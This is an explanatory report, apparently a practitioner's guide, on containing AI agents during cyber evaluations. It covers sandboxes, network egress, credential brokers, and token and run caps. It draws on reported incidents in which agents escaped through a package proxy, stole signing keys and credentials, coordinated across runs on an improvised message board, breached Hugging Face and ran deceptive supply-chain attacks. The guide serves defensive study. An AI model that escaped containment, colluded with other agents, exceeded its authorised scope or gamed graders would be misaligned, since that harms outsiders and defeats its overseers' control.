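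A microVM also gives the agent access to whatever the evaluator shares with it. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a commercial product that runs each coding agent in a microVM, where it cannot see the host's processes or any files outside the boundary. The University of Cambridge's guide to such sandboxes lists what the agent can still use, including the working copy of the user's project and any outbound traffic the network policy allows. Project files remain after the run, and if someone later executes one on the host, any code the agent put in it gets the access that the microVM had denied.

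A sandbox may also fail to hide who is running it. In April 2026, AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. That information stays with the evaluator if the sandbox is sealed, but an agent with a route out could send it to anyone.

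### How a network request leaves the sandbox

Even a perfect virtual machine does not block traffic that the evaluator lets out, though much of the discussion after OpenAI's breach was about replacing containers with virtual machines. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* argues for virtual machines but concludes that isolation alone is not enough and that agents also need networks that deny traffic by default.

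Suppose the agent now tries to install a package from a public registry. Its computer has the registry's name but not its numerical address, so it queries a domain name system (DNS) server. It then tries to open a connection to the address it receives. A firewall, either on the sandbox's host or further along the network, checks the attempt against its rules and allows or drops it. Allowed traffic leaves through a gateway.

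A network that blocks all traffic except to listed destinations is safer than one that allows all traffic except to listed destinations, because an address that nobody thought of stays blocked. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April 2026. This did not prevent the incidents it disclosed in July, because those evaluations ran in Irregular's environment, where Anthropic's firewall rules did not apply. Anthropic now says that its security work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

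An evaluator who blocks all destinations has to put the useful ones on an approved list. Such lists usually allow more than they appear to, because large websites share addresses with others and a site approved for downloads may also accept uploads. Before the breach, OpenAI had a service of this kind, a web cache that let some research workloads read internet content under central controls. On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face through this cache, not through the package proxy. They also set up a relay on the site and used it to reach a search engine. Approving a site that lets its users run programs can therefore give access to sites that aren't on the list.

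DNS needs its own rule because queries and replies can carry a little data out of and into the sandbox, even when the evaluator blocks all other connections. A DNS server that can't answer a query usually forwards it to other servers on the internet. The sandbox therefore needs either no DNS or an internal server that answers only for approved names and forwards nothing.

A second firewall matters when the agent has taken over the machine that enforces the first. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked an agent that had taken over its virtual machine. The firewalls have to be independent, because if both take their settings from one management system, an agent with administrator rights over that system can open both. Something close to this happened on 19 July, when agents started to alter the boundary meant to contain them by using stolen credentials to create public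 load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. Load balancers accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines, and OpenAI says that these may have exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure.

### Four network designs

Evaluators choose roughly among four arrangements, though one organisation may use several for different tasks.

| Design | What the agent can use | What remains exposed |
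|---|---|---|
| No network | Only what the evaluator loaded beforehand | The host, and the link to the harness |
| Internal package copies | Software that the evaluator has stored | The package server, especially if it can contact the internet |
| Filtered access | Approved sites, or stored pages from them | The filtering software, and everything the approved sites let a visitor do |
| Live internet | Anything public | Everyone on the internet |

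Even the strictest design usually needs some outside connection, because the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations permits one, to the model's API. A harness like Inspect runs outside the sandbox and can make that connection itself, so the sandbox may not need one.

An internal copy can be a server that fetches packages from the internet or a store that an operator fills, and the first is much riskier. OpenAI used the first kind, partly as a safety measure, since it kept containers from contacting public registries directly. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that this was "entirely unnecessary". In his design, the agent asks a human operator or another agent for a package, and the operator puts it in a location that the agent can read but not write to. The server in the sandbox then needs no internet connection that an attacker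 could use.

A read-only location would also have prevented the message board. Supposedly separate runs are connected if they can all write to the same server. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on the proxy because they could write to it, and cutting the proxy off from the internet would not have stopped them. After the proxy was rebuilt, agents resumed leaving notes there in another form.

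AISI's July evaluation used the last design in the table. OpenAI explains in its account of third-party cyber evaluations that the task prompt listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI meant to authorise the agents to touch only what was inside the simulated network, but it did not tell them how they could use the open internet. A boundary of this kind exists only in the prompt and the evaluator's intentions, and the network itself allowed far more than AISI had authorised.

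### Indirect routes

OpenAI's ExploitGym sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the package proxy did. A proxy's software controls which requests from inside the sandbox are forwarded to the internet. A flaw in that filtering gives every agent that can reach the proxy the same internet access as the proxy.

Firewalls don't help much when an agent gets out through a proxy, because the traffic comes from a machine with permission to send it. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct route out, but the agent later got out through the proxy. A second firewall with the same exception for the proxy would not have prevented this.

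Repairing such a service may not be enough. When OpenAI rebuilt the proxy in early July, it blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the proxy failed, but another succeeded about 35 hours later because the proxy was still connected to the internet and agents had found a different flaw.

The models in Anthropic's cases needed no such skill because the connection in Irregular's environment was open. They could send ordinary requests and receive ordinary replies. A simple test before the run, such as trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox, would have revealed the mistake. The same test in OpenAI's sandbox would have failed to connect, and staff might well have taken this as proof that the environment was sealed.

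Indirect routes also become riskier as models improve, whereas an open path is already dangerous with almost any agent, even a fairly weak one. An indirect route is only as safe as the permitted service is hard to attack, and each generation of models is better at attacking it. Two years of using the same package proxy without trouble is therefore little evidence that it will contain the next model.

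Misconfigurations are probably still a more common problem than sandbox escapes. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems beyond the sandbox. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk internal cyber evaluations to stronger isolation, which helps prevent escapes but does little about a connection that someone leaves open.

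### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI began with emergency measures. On 20 July it required microVMs throughout its research container service and at first denied all outbound traffic from workloads there. It blocked access to the package proxy and later removed the proxy from the service. It also deleted private network links to the web cache and added controls to stop anyone creating internet-facing load balancers.

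In August, OpenAI set out a long-term design based on the assumption that agents will sometimes take over a workload, a service or a whole machine. Code from high-risk or untrusted models must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure, restrict the code's network traffic to both internal and external destinations. Technical controls should prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundary or opening new paths out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that the sandboxes can still reach.

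The ban on "direct or transitive" internet access for high-risk workloads is the most important change for the July breach. The old rule did not cover transitive access, which is access through another service. The ban on workloads altering their own boundary responds to what happened on 19 July. Two network layers would have helped less in July, because the existing firewall blocked the direct route, but they would matter if an agent took control of one layer.

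As an exception, high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads may use the same service to fetch live pages, case by case. If one service does both, it has an internet connection, and a flaw in it could let a high-risk agent fetch live pages too. OpenAI does not explain how it keeps the two uses apart. This setup is uncomfortably similar to the one that failed, even if the new service is much better protected.

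OpenAI reports that the July measures are done, but says that it "is narrowing or removing" outbound access across its research clusters. The goal is that even someone who controlled an entire cluster would find "minimal, if any, paths outward". Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so no outside party has checked this account.

### Do evaluations need the internet?

After the breach, several practitioners argued that such an evaluation should have had no internet path at all. iximiuz Labs warns that limited network access does not stay limited for long. Keirstead asked why OpenAI had not made egress impossible, and said that high-security tests routinely use a hardware data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction.

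A diode would suit the delivery of packages, which only have to travel inward. It is harder to use for a whole evaluation, because the harness has to send commands in, get output back and pass it to the model. A company could put the harness and its own model inside the sealed area and let only results out at the end. An outside evaluator using the model through an API cannot do this, because it does not have the weights.

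OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing* proposes a more practical setup, in which the evaluator keeps an internal registry of packages, replaces outside services with local imitations and adds firewall rules that drop all traffic to unapproved addresses. OpenHands has a commercial interest because it sells agent software, but the proposal is sensible. It argues that an agent that exploited an unknown flaw in this system still couldn't reach the outside network. This is true only if the rules also cover the package server. OpenAI had strict rules for its agents and a looser one for its proxy, and the looser one was enough for the agents to get out. OpenHands admits that somebody has to keep the registry and the imitations up to date.

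Evaluators have reasons to want more access than this. AISI gave its agents live access for realism. In its 2025 toolkit, it had criticised existing sandboxes as too restrictive, for example because they ran Python safely but blocked access to the internet or to files, and noted that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. If an agent fails because it could not download a tool, the evaluator will underestimate it. The company may then release it with safeguards that are too weak, which can harm far more people than one leaky evaluation.

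The argument for internet access is weak for software packages, since stored copies work nearly as well. In December 2026, AISI itself provided evidence that evaluations do not generally need the internet. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted route through them. The agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with many security tools, and had to gain control of the research part of the network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every evaluation with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

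AISI found that the successful agents built or repaired their own tools when needed. Evaluators can detect a dangerous skill in models this capable without giving them internet access. Withholding access may matter more for weaker models, which depend on tools other people have written. GPT-5.6 Sol might have done better with live access, but the results don't show that it would.

Other skills are hard to test without the live internet. An agent can't show offline that it can research a real organisation's staff, find leaked credentials or persuade a stranger to run a file. These are also the worst tasks to give live access, because they endanger outsiders the most.

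Policy has become stricter. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations. Anthropic runs evaluations offline by default but allows exceptions. When an exception involves a pre-release model, Anthropic first works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

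### Simulating the internet

A third option is to let the agent attack an imitation of the outside world. AISI did this after its July incident and published the results on 28 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reports that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people install, as Mythos 5 had tried to do on GitHub.

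AISI switched off the model's cyber classifiers and ran the test in a sandbox without internet access. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes how a typical attack unfolded. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Astra then proposed an attack on targets outside the evaluation, chose a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It created false identities, used them to submit harmless contributions and supportive comments, and eventually got the simulated project's reviewer to approve the malicious change.

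According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI tested stricter wording that limited the scope to a list of local systems, Astra still completed attacks on simulated internet targets, but only occasionally. The 29.2% seems to come from runs with the original wording, so it is not the rate at which Astra disobeyed an explicit limit.

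The figure does not measure how often Astra would succeed on the real internet either. A run counted only if the model completed the attack, so the figure depends on how easily the simulated reviewer gave in as well as on what the model was willing to do. In July, the real maintainer refused the change. Punto Informatico notes that creating an identity often takes an email address and a test designed to exclude bots. The starting point also matters, because a model that has just read about a string of failures may be more willing to try something drastic than one at the start of an ordinary run.

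AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it suspects it is being tested. The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate because all three faced the same kind of simulation, provided they were about equally likely to recognize it as one.

The harness's automated replies probably affected the result. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the other models ever did, and the harness replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An unattended evaluation needs some answer to such requests, and a fixed refusal would have been safer. It would also have let AISI see whether Astra obeys a refusal.

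AISI reproduced the most serious behaviour of its July incident without exposing any outsider to it. It could also vary the instructions and compare models, which would be irresponsible with real maintainers. This considerably weakens the case for live access, even for tasks that involve deceiving people.

Simulation also has limits. Developers must build each website, account system and reviewer that the agent might turn to, and they can include only what they think of. AISI knew to simulate an open-source project because an agent had already attacked a real one. It says that information from past incidents is valuable for such tests, but that spotting failures no earlier model has shown remains "an urgent and open technical question".

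Simulating the internet may also make models more likely to mistake a real network for a simulated one. In the Irregular runs, Anthropic's agents had reason to think that everything they encountered was part of an exercise, and some kept believing this despite evidence against it. That belief becomes more reasonable as evaluators build convincing imitations of the internet more often, so they can rely less on an agent's own caution if a connection is left open by mistake. Full simulation therefore needs a network boundary at least as strict as that of any other offline test.

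Sealing a test can make it less realistic. Zero Energy, which was also a full simulation, had no cloud identity services, although most real organisations depend on them. AISI also had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they did not work well when one virtual machine ran inside another. The missing protections probably made the network easier to attack.

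A router in the range was also misconfigured, even though the security company SpecterOps had helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its architecture. The error let agents reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the outer ones. This made the task easier than AISI had intended, but it put no outsider at risk because the internet was off. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test agents separately from outside and from inside.

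## Separating credentials

Even a sealed evaluation uses passwords and keys. An agent that obtains one can do whatever its owner is allowed to do, without exploiting any flaw. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face breach, once the agents had broken into a first machine, nearly every further step used credentials that the company's systems accepted by design, or permissions that somebody had already granted. Evaluators therefore have to decide which credentials an agent can reach, and make those as useless as possible outside its own run.

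### Who should hold which credential

A typical evaluation uses at least five kinds of credential. The table suggests a holder, lifetime and set of permissions for each. The launcher is the program that starts and removes sandboxes, and the broker is a small server described below.

| Credential | Holder | Lifetime | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for the model's API | The harness or a broker, outside the sandbox | One evaluation | Calls to the model under test, up to a spending limit |
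| Package server | The sandbox, with a different credential for each run | One run | Downloading approved packages |
| Storage for transcripts and results | The harness | One run | Adding files to that run's folder, but not changing or deleting them |
| Cloud account | The launcher | A few minutes at the start and end of a run | Creating and deleting machines in the evaluation account |
| Grader's secret | The grader, on its own machine | One run | Checking that run's answer |

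Anthropic covers only the first row in its practices for outside evaluators, and asks them to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The other rows follow the same ordinary principle of giving a credential only to the component that needs it.

For packages, having no credential is better still. A read-only package store that only the sandbox can reach doesn't need one, so there is no package credential for the agent to steal.

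Credentials for transcript storage need care because the transcript is the evidence of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that several of OpenAI's agents realised they could edit logs inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that those logs were not the authoritative record. An agent with a credential for the real store could have tried to edit the authoritative record itself.

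The cloud account is the most dangerous of the five, since it can create machines and open network paths. It is also easy to expose by accident. Cloud providers usually let a machine request temporary credentials from an internal address, so that nobody has to store a password on it. Any program on the machine can make that request unless an operator blocks it. The security vendor Anzenna lists this block among the controls that failed at Hugging Face, where agents that controlled one data-processing worker obtained the credentials of the machine it ran on. An evaluator should block the sandbox's access to the address and give the host almost no permissions, in case the agent escapes.

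Agents can also steal credentials stored on a disk. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents took credentials belonging to the company's software build system from files on a machine they had compromised.

People tend to overlook the grader's secret, perhaps because it doesn't look like a password. ExploitGym calculates each correct flag from a secret value. Wijk and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's agents extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched a flag calculated with the default value. OpenAI had apparently never changed the default. If OpenAI had generated a new random value for each run and stored it only with the grader, knowing the method would not have been enough to calculate the flag.

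### How a broker adds the key

A harness that runs outside the sandbox, like Inspect, calls the model from there, so the sandbox never needs the API key. Other agents, such as command-line coding agents, run inside the sandbox alongside the files they edit and call the model from there. For these, an evaluator can either put the key in the sandbox, where the agent can read it, or set up a broker outside that holds the key.

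Before the run, the launcher registers the sandbox with the broker and sets the agent program to use the broker's address in place of the model API's. If the program won't start without an API key, the launcher supplies a dummy value.

The agent program then sends its request, containing the conversation so far and the dummy value. The broker first identifies the run that sent it. It should use the network connection for this where possible, because an agent can copy another run's identifier more easily than it can take over another sandbox's connection. The broker then checks that the run is still active and that the request is for the permitted model.

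If the request passes, the broker replaces the dummy value with the real key and sends the request to the provider over an encrypted connection. It then strips anything that might reveal the key from the reply, such as an error message that repeats the original request, and passes the rest to the sandbox. The key never enters the sandbox's memory, files or network traffic.

The operator has to fix the destination in the broker's settings, where the agent can't change it. A broker that added the key to requests for any address would eventually send the key to the wrong one. The filter on replies also matters, because OpenAI lists credential reflection, in which a service returns a secret it should have kept, among the weaknesses its agents used in July.

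The agent can still use the model through the broker, so it can waste money or ask for help with something outside its task. But it can't post the key for other agents or keep using it after the run. This would have mattered at OpenAI, where agents posted stolen credentials on the message board and agents in separate runs used them.

A broker is risky for the same reason as the package proxy, because it is a privileged program with an outside connection and has to read whatever the agent sends. The best defence is probably to keep it small. OpenAI's proxy stored files, handled several package formats and ran add-on scripts, and the agents used all of these features. A broker for a single API needs none of them and should store nothing that an agent can write. For the riskiest models, an evaluator could give every run its own broker and key, so that a flaw in one broker would expose only that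 run's key.

### One identity per run

If the sandbox needs a credential, it should get one that is unique to the run. The launcher requests the credential when the run starts and revokes it when the run ends, and each server records the run's name with every action. Staff can then trace an unexpected file to the run that wrote it and revoke that run's access without disrupting the others.

When workloads share a credential, the server's records show all their activity under one user. Staff may hesitate to revoke the credential to stop one agent, because that would stop everyone else using it. OpenAI lists poor attribution of models' network actions among the risks it had designed its controls to address, so sharing one credential among many workloads worked against its own aims.

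However, separate identities don't necessarily keep runs isolated. Wijk and colleagues understood that the package proxy was not designed to isolate its users. Agents could see other agents' downloads in its cache before any of them had tried to communicate, and would still have seen them if each agent had used a different password. Each run also needs its own space on the server, or a server where other runs can't see anything it does.

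### Expiry, separate accounts and revocation

Making a credential expire when the run ends prevents anyone who finds it later from using it, but offers much less protection against an agent that uses it immediately. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), agents were using Hugging Face's temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses by 17:33 on 11 July, less than an hour and a half after first running a command on one of its workers. About five hours later, they reached a connector whose credential effectively granted administrator rights.

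A one-hour expiry time might not have slowed them much, because they controlled machines that could request new credentials. Binding each credential to its intended network would have been more useful, because the cloud provider would then have refused it from anywhere else.

Limiting how many times a key can be used can also help. Intelliway counts 181 times that agents enrolled a sandbox in Hugging Face's private network, each time under a random name. If they used the one stolen key every time, as seems likely, a single-use key would have prevented nearly all of these enrollments.

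Evaluations should also have their own cloud account, with its own administrators and secrets store. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and the separation between its research systems and its products may be part of the reason. The research systems were much less separated from one another. The secrets store that agents read on 19 July held master keys for the package proxy and credentials for the security monitoring tool. A test of hacking ability should not have a path to the credentials for the service that contains it or the tool that monitors it. The riskiest evaluations therefore need to be separated from other research as well as from products.

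Anthropic says its security drive this spring reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that is always on instead of granted for a task. The drive also made internal services verify each other's identity and retired some shared ones. These are good measures, but Anthropic gives no figures for them, and the drive was aimed mainly at its own systems, not at evaluations run on someone else's systems.

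Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. An operator can revoke an ordinary password by deleting its entry, because the server looks it up each time it is used. Many modern credentials are short statements ("this user is an administrator until noon") that a server signs with a secret key. Any server that can check the signature accepts them, and there may be no entry to delete. The operator must then keep a list of cancelled credentials or replace the signing key, which cancels everything signed with it.

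Anyone who steals the signing key can create credentials with any name, permissions and expiry date. Revoking them one at a time won't stop the thief, who can keep making more.

It is also hard to know which credentials to revoke. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. This was prudent, because an intruder may leave little sign of having read a secret. One stored object that the agents read contained 136 keys, according to trackr.live.

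### OpenAI's shared credential, before and after

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a package-proxy credential that let agents write files as well as install software. OpenAI dates the first file the agents wrote to 20 April, about three weeks before the first note on the message board.

On 26 June, agents used a flaw in how the proxy renewed credentials to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Within 22 minutes, they had created two administrator accounts. Withdrawing the shared credential that evening would probably have been too late, since the new accounts did not depend on it.

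Separate credentials for each run might not have stopped this either. Exploiting the flaw seems to have required only a valid, ordinary credential, which every run would still have had. But OpenAI could have seen which runs were responsible, and the agents would have had more trouble passing as normal traffic.

After discovering the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the time the rebuilt proxy was in service on 6 July, OpenAI had stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and had blocked the vulnerable functions.

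The June route no longer worked, but on 9 July agents obtained ordinary credentials again, from a part of the proxy that issued them without checking who was asking. These credentials were valid for a year. The agents then tried to gain administrator rights and failed.

Blocking the vulnerable functions probably did more than removing the shared credential, because the agents had already found a substitute for the credential by the time it was removed. But OpenAI made the changes together, and the anonymous credentials may have carried fewer permissions than the shared one, so the effects can't be separated with confidence.

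The removal also didn't give each run its own identity. New workloads could still install packages, which suggests that the proxy was now serving them without a credential. Staff can't tell anonymous agents apart any better than agents that share a password. JFrog, which makes the proxy, ships it with anonymous access off and advises customers to leave it off, according to ToolsLib (2026). OpenAI doesn't explain why its rebuilt server allowed anonymous access.

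The agents kept posting messages after the rebuild. The board that Wijk and colleagues studied began on 8 July, two days later, and an agent could post there with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The shared credential had made the first message board easy to build, but agents could still communicate without it because all the server's users could see what the others had done.

On 13 July, agents regained administrator rights through a flaw in how the proxy processed one type of package. The flaw let them run their own code on the server, where they stole the signing key and created an administrator credential. Half an hour later, they were using the credential to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

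The agents took the server's key, so better handling of their own credentials could not have prevented this. Some organisations keep signing keys in a separate device that produces signatures but never releases the key. With such a device, an intruder controlling the proxy could still have requested signatures, but could not have copied the key or left it for others to use.

The agents left the signing key in a part of the proxy's cache that anyone could read, along with the material needed to decrypt it and code for making credentials. On 19 July, a different internal model found these in a separate run. The agents in that run made a new administrator credential, and the proxy accepted it. OpenAI says this model comes from the same family as Astra, which it calls its next model, but had different post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour).

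This second group did not need a new flaw to become administrators. A patch for the package-processing flaw, applied on 18 July, would not have kept them out, because the stolen key still worked. Clearing the cache would have removed the copy they found. Replacing the signing key would have been better because it would have made every copy useless, including one that agents had sent to an outside site. OpenAI did neither in time because it had not yet discovered the theft.

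In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that agents had used for messages. One of the accounts had existed for about eight hours. Staff also added protections against the package-processing flaw. OpenAI began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. It later removed the proxy from the research container service, which made the leftover key useless there.

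Patching alone would have been a poor reason to keep the proxy. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) presents quick repair as essential, and JFrog did release fixes within weeks. Willison (2026), a software developer, notes that the release notes for the repaired version, 7.161.15, credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. But that version had another flaw, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security covered in *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). Attackers were reportedly exploiting it by early September. An evaluator who runs a product like this should assume that it contains at least one more flaw, and give the product as few valuable credentials as possible.

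OpenAI says in its report that least privilege (giving each credential only the permissions its job requires) and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever". But its published plan is mostly about networks, sandboxes, monitoring and model training, and does not commit OpenAI to issuing a separate credential for each run.

### A stolen credential that led nowhere

Least privilege worked in one part of the Hugging Face breach. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had run code on a production worker obtained temporary credentials for the machine hosting that worker. The credentials let it read information about the machine and the worker's own container, but the system denied its attempts to list other parts of the cluster or read stored secrets.

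Anzenna reports a similar result for the machine's permissions in the cloud account. The policy denied every request that would have changed anything, so the agent got "a map, not control". A map is still useful to an attacker, but the agent was trying to get much more.

Other agents in the same breach went much further because they found other credentials. OpenAI says one used the worker's service account, an identity that the software on the worker uses, to read the credential for a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. According to trackr.live, the clusters shared that credential and it carried full administrator rights, so the agent became administrator of two clusters within a second.

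According to trackr.live, the most damaging mistake was a role that let its holder start containers anywhere in a cluster. The password for the internal database never changed, and the agents could read it directly from the worker.

The worker therefore had access to both narrow and very broad permissions, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the narrow ones. Restricting the sandbox's credential does little if a powerful one remains on the host. Before a run, it is worth listing every credential reachable from the sandbox or the host and checking what the most powerful one allows.

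If evaluators set permissions too tightly, some tasks will break, and agents facing broken tasks are more likely to look for a workaround. That is a reason to test permissions on a harmless run first, but not to make them broad.

### Credentials that strangers had exposed

The evaluator or a victim had issued the credentials discussed so far and could cancel them. OpenAI's agents also used credentials that people had accidentally published. As early as 13 May, a training agent with web access used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file, and other agents found six more later that month. On 9 July, evaluation agents found a login in a public archive of pasted text. The login was for an account at another company, and the agents used that account until 13 July to store stolen material and attack code.

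The next day, an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that started the main attack. It checked that the accounts could write to the platform before it posted the credentials to the message board.

An evaluator can't shorten the life of such credentials, narrow their permissions or revoke them, and it usually doesn't know they exist. Decoy credentials can raise an alarm when an agent tries one, but they don't disable the real ones.

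Sometimes the agent doesn't need a credential. The application on Modal that OpenAI's agents broke into did not require a login, and Anthropic's models got into some systems by guessing weak passwords.

The most reliable protection is to block every route from the agent to services that would accept a third party's credentials, including indirect routes such as the package proxy. Evaluators should also scan public datasets for credentials before copying the data into a sandbox. The 14 credentials came from a public dataset, and an offline copy would have contained them too. They would become dangerous as soon as a flaw in the sandbox let the agent reach outside services.

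If an agent uses a stranger's credential, the evaluator can only ask the issuing company to cancel it. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face credentials it found among its agents' files, but not until 20 July. Four days earlier, Hugging Face had advised its users to replace their access credentials, without knowing whose agents had been using them.

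## Limiting tokens, time and the number of runs

An agent that searches a sandbox for long enough may find a flaw the evaluator missed, and thousands of agents will find it sooner than one. Caps on tokens, time and runs limit this searching. Their main use is probably to keep an incident small, because they do not strengthen any boundary and an agent can do serious damage even within a modest allowance.

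### What evaluators can cap

Evaluators already use caps to control costs and compare models fairly. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), a test of how well agents use tools, uses several. The model's provider cuts off any reply at 1,024 tokens, which also ends the run. The harness allows 128,000 tokens for the whole run and two more tool calls than the minimum the task needs. It also stops a run once the agent can no longer succeed with the calls it has left.

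Each kind of cap is enforced in its own place. In the table, "launcher" means the component that starts and removes sandboxes, and "broker" means the component that holds the API key.

| Cap | Where to enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per reply | The model's API | Any number of further replies |
| Tokens per run | The harness or the broker | Programs the agent has already started |
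| Number of actions | The harness | Long scripts that count as one action |
| Elapsed time | The launcher | Fast attacks |
| Processor and memory | The host | Work on other machines the agent has taken over |
| Spending | The provider's account settings or the broker | Anything free |
| Connections per minute | The firewall or the shared server | Slow traffic from many agents |
| Parallel runs | The launcher | Runs that follow one another |

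Counting actions is a fair way to compare models but a weak containment control, because an agent can put a thousand steps into one script and use only one action. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a limited budget among several problems, counts each command an agent executes. When the budget runs out, the software blocks further commands but still lets the agent submit its answers.

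Time limits have to stop the agent and its target at the same time. In one of the Irregular runs, only the target stopped, and the agent looked for a replacement target on the internet.

The agent must also be unable to change the count. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, keeps the budget in a separate authorisation service. The other services check that enough budget remains before doing any work for the agent, and record the cost afterwards. Once the budget runs out, the agent can't start anything that costs money, and any training job already running is stopped. Stopping these jobs matters for containment because a cap that only blocks new requests would let them continue.

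If a system checks the budget before each request but records usage afterwards, two requests that arrive together can both pass the check before either one's usage is recorded. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one request at a time read and change the counter. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, compared a properly locked counter with two more elaborate systems. None of the three let an agent exceed its cap. One of the more elaborate systems built the check into the programming language's type system, and its only advantage was that a programmer could not bypass it.

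Telling the agent about its cap does not replace enforcing it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained to manage a budget and reminded after every turn how much was left, and concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), a controlled experiment on coding agents, announcing an enforced cap did not help. Success was 2.8 and 4.2 percentage points lower with the announcement in the two comparisons, and the announcement did no better than a sentence containing no information.

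### Why a cap on each run is not enough

A cap on each run limits the whole evaluation only if the runs stay separate. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, most of them in evaluations or internal tests. In all seven incidents that involved several agents, the agents communicated through a shared channel they had improvised, such as a package server or public messages on a code-hosting site.

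In the largest case, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents pooled computing power across separate runs by dividing up the work, with some looking for flaws, others searching for credentials and others coordinating. If 1,200 such agents each have ten million tokens, the group has twelve billion. An agent about to run out of tokens can also leave its findings for the next one.

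Wijk and colleagues describe a handover of this kind. About ten hours after one agent set up the message board, a new agent arrived with the same task, and the first agent gave it a file of research on how to cheat. The new agent became the most important coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The project would have continued even if a strict token limit had ended the first agent's run.

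Caps on connections have a similar weakness. The agents on the message board posted an average of about 60 messages and files each over five days, so a limit of one message a minute for each agent would hardly have affected the average participant, though agents must have read far more often than they wrote. A limit on total traffic to the package proxy would have been more useful, but it might have delayed discovery. OpenAI found that the first proxy had been compromised only because the agents had overloaded it. If a rate limit had kept the server running, staff might not have looked unless reaching the limit had raised an alert.

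The agents also installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. It used Hugging Face's processors, so a limit in OpenAI's sandbox could not have slowed it, and it could have continued after the run that installed it ended.

The evaluator therefore also needs caps for the evaluation as a whole, including on the number of agents running at once and the total tokens used. If runs started by different teams share any services, the launcher has to count them toward the same caps. A pause between batches would help too. OpenAI started further batches of ExploitGym agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them joined the board just as the attack on Hugging Face was beginning.

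### Reasoning effort and unsolved tasks

The best evidence that the size of the allowance matters comes from OpenAI, which gave agents a range of reasoning allowances during ExploitGym. It reports that agents with larger allowances were more likely to probe their sandbox and take part in the message board. Its summary of the incident adds that the main drivers were agents using very large amounts of reasoning effort.

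OpenAI also looked at which tasks the agents had been working on. Each ExploitGym task names a program and a real vulnerability in it that the agent must use, as *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* explains. Some of these vulnerabilities may not allow the required attack. OpenAI's version had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

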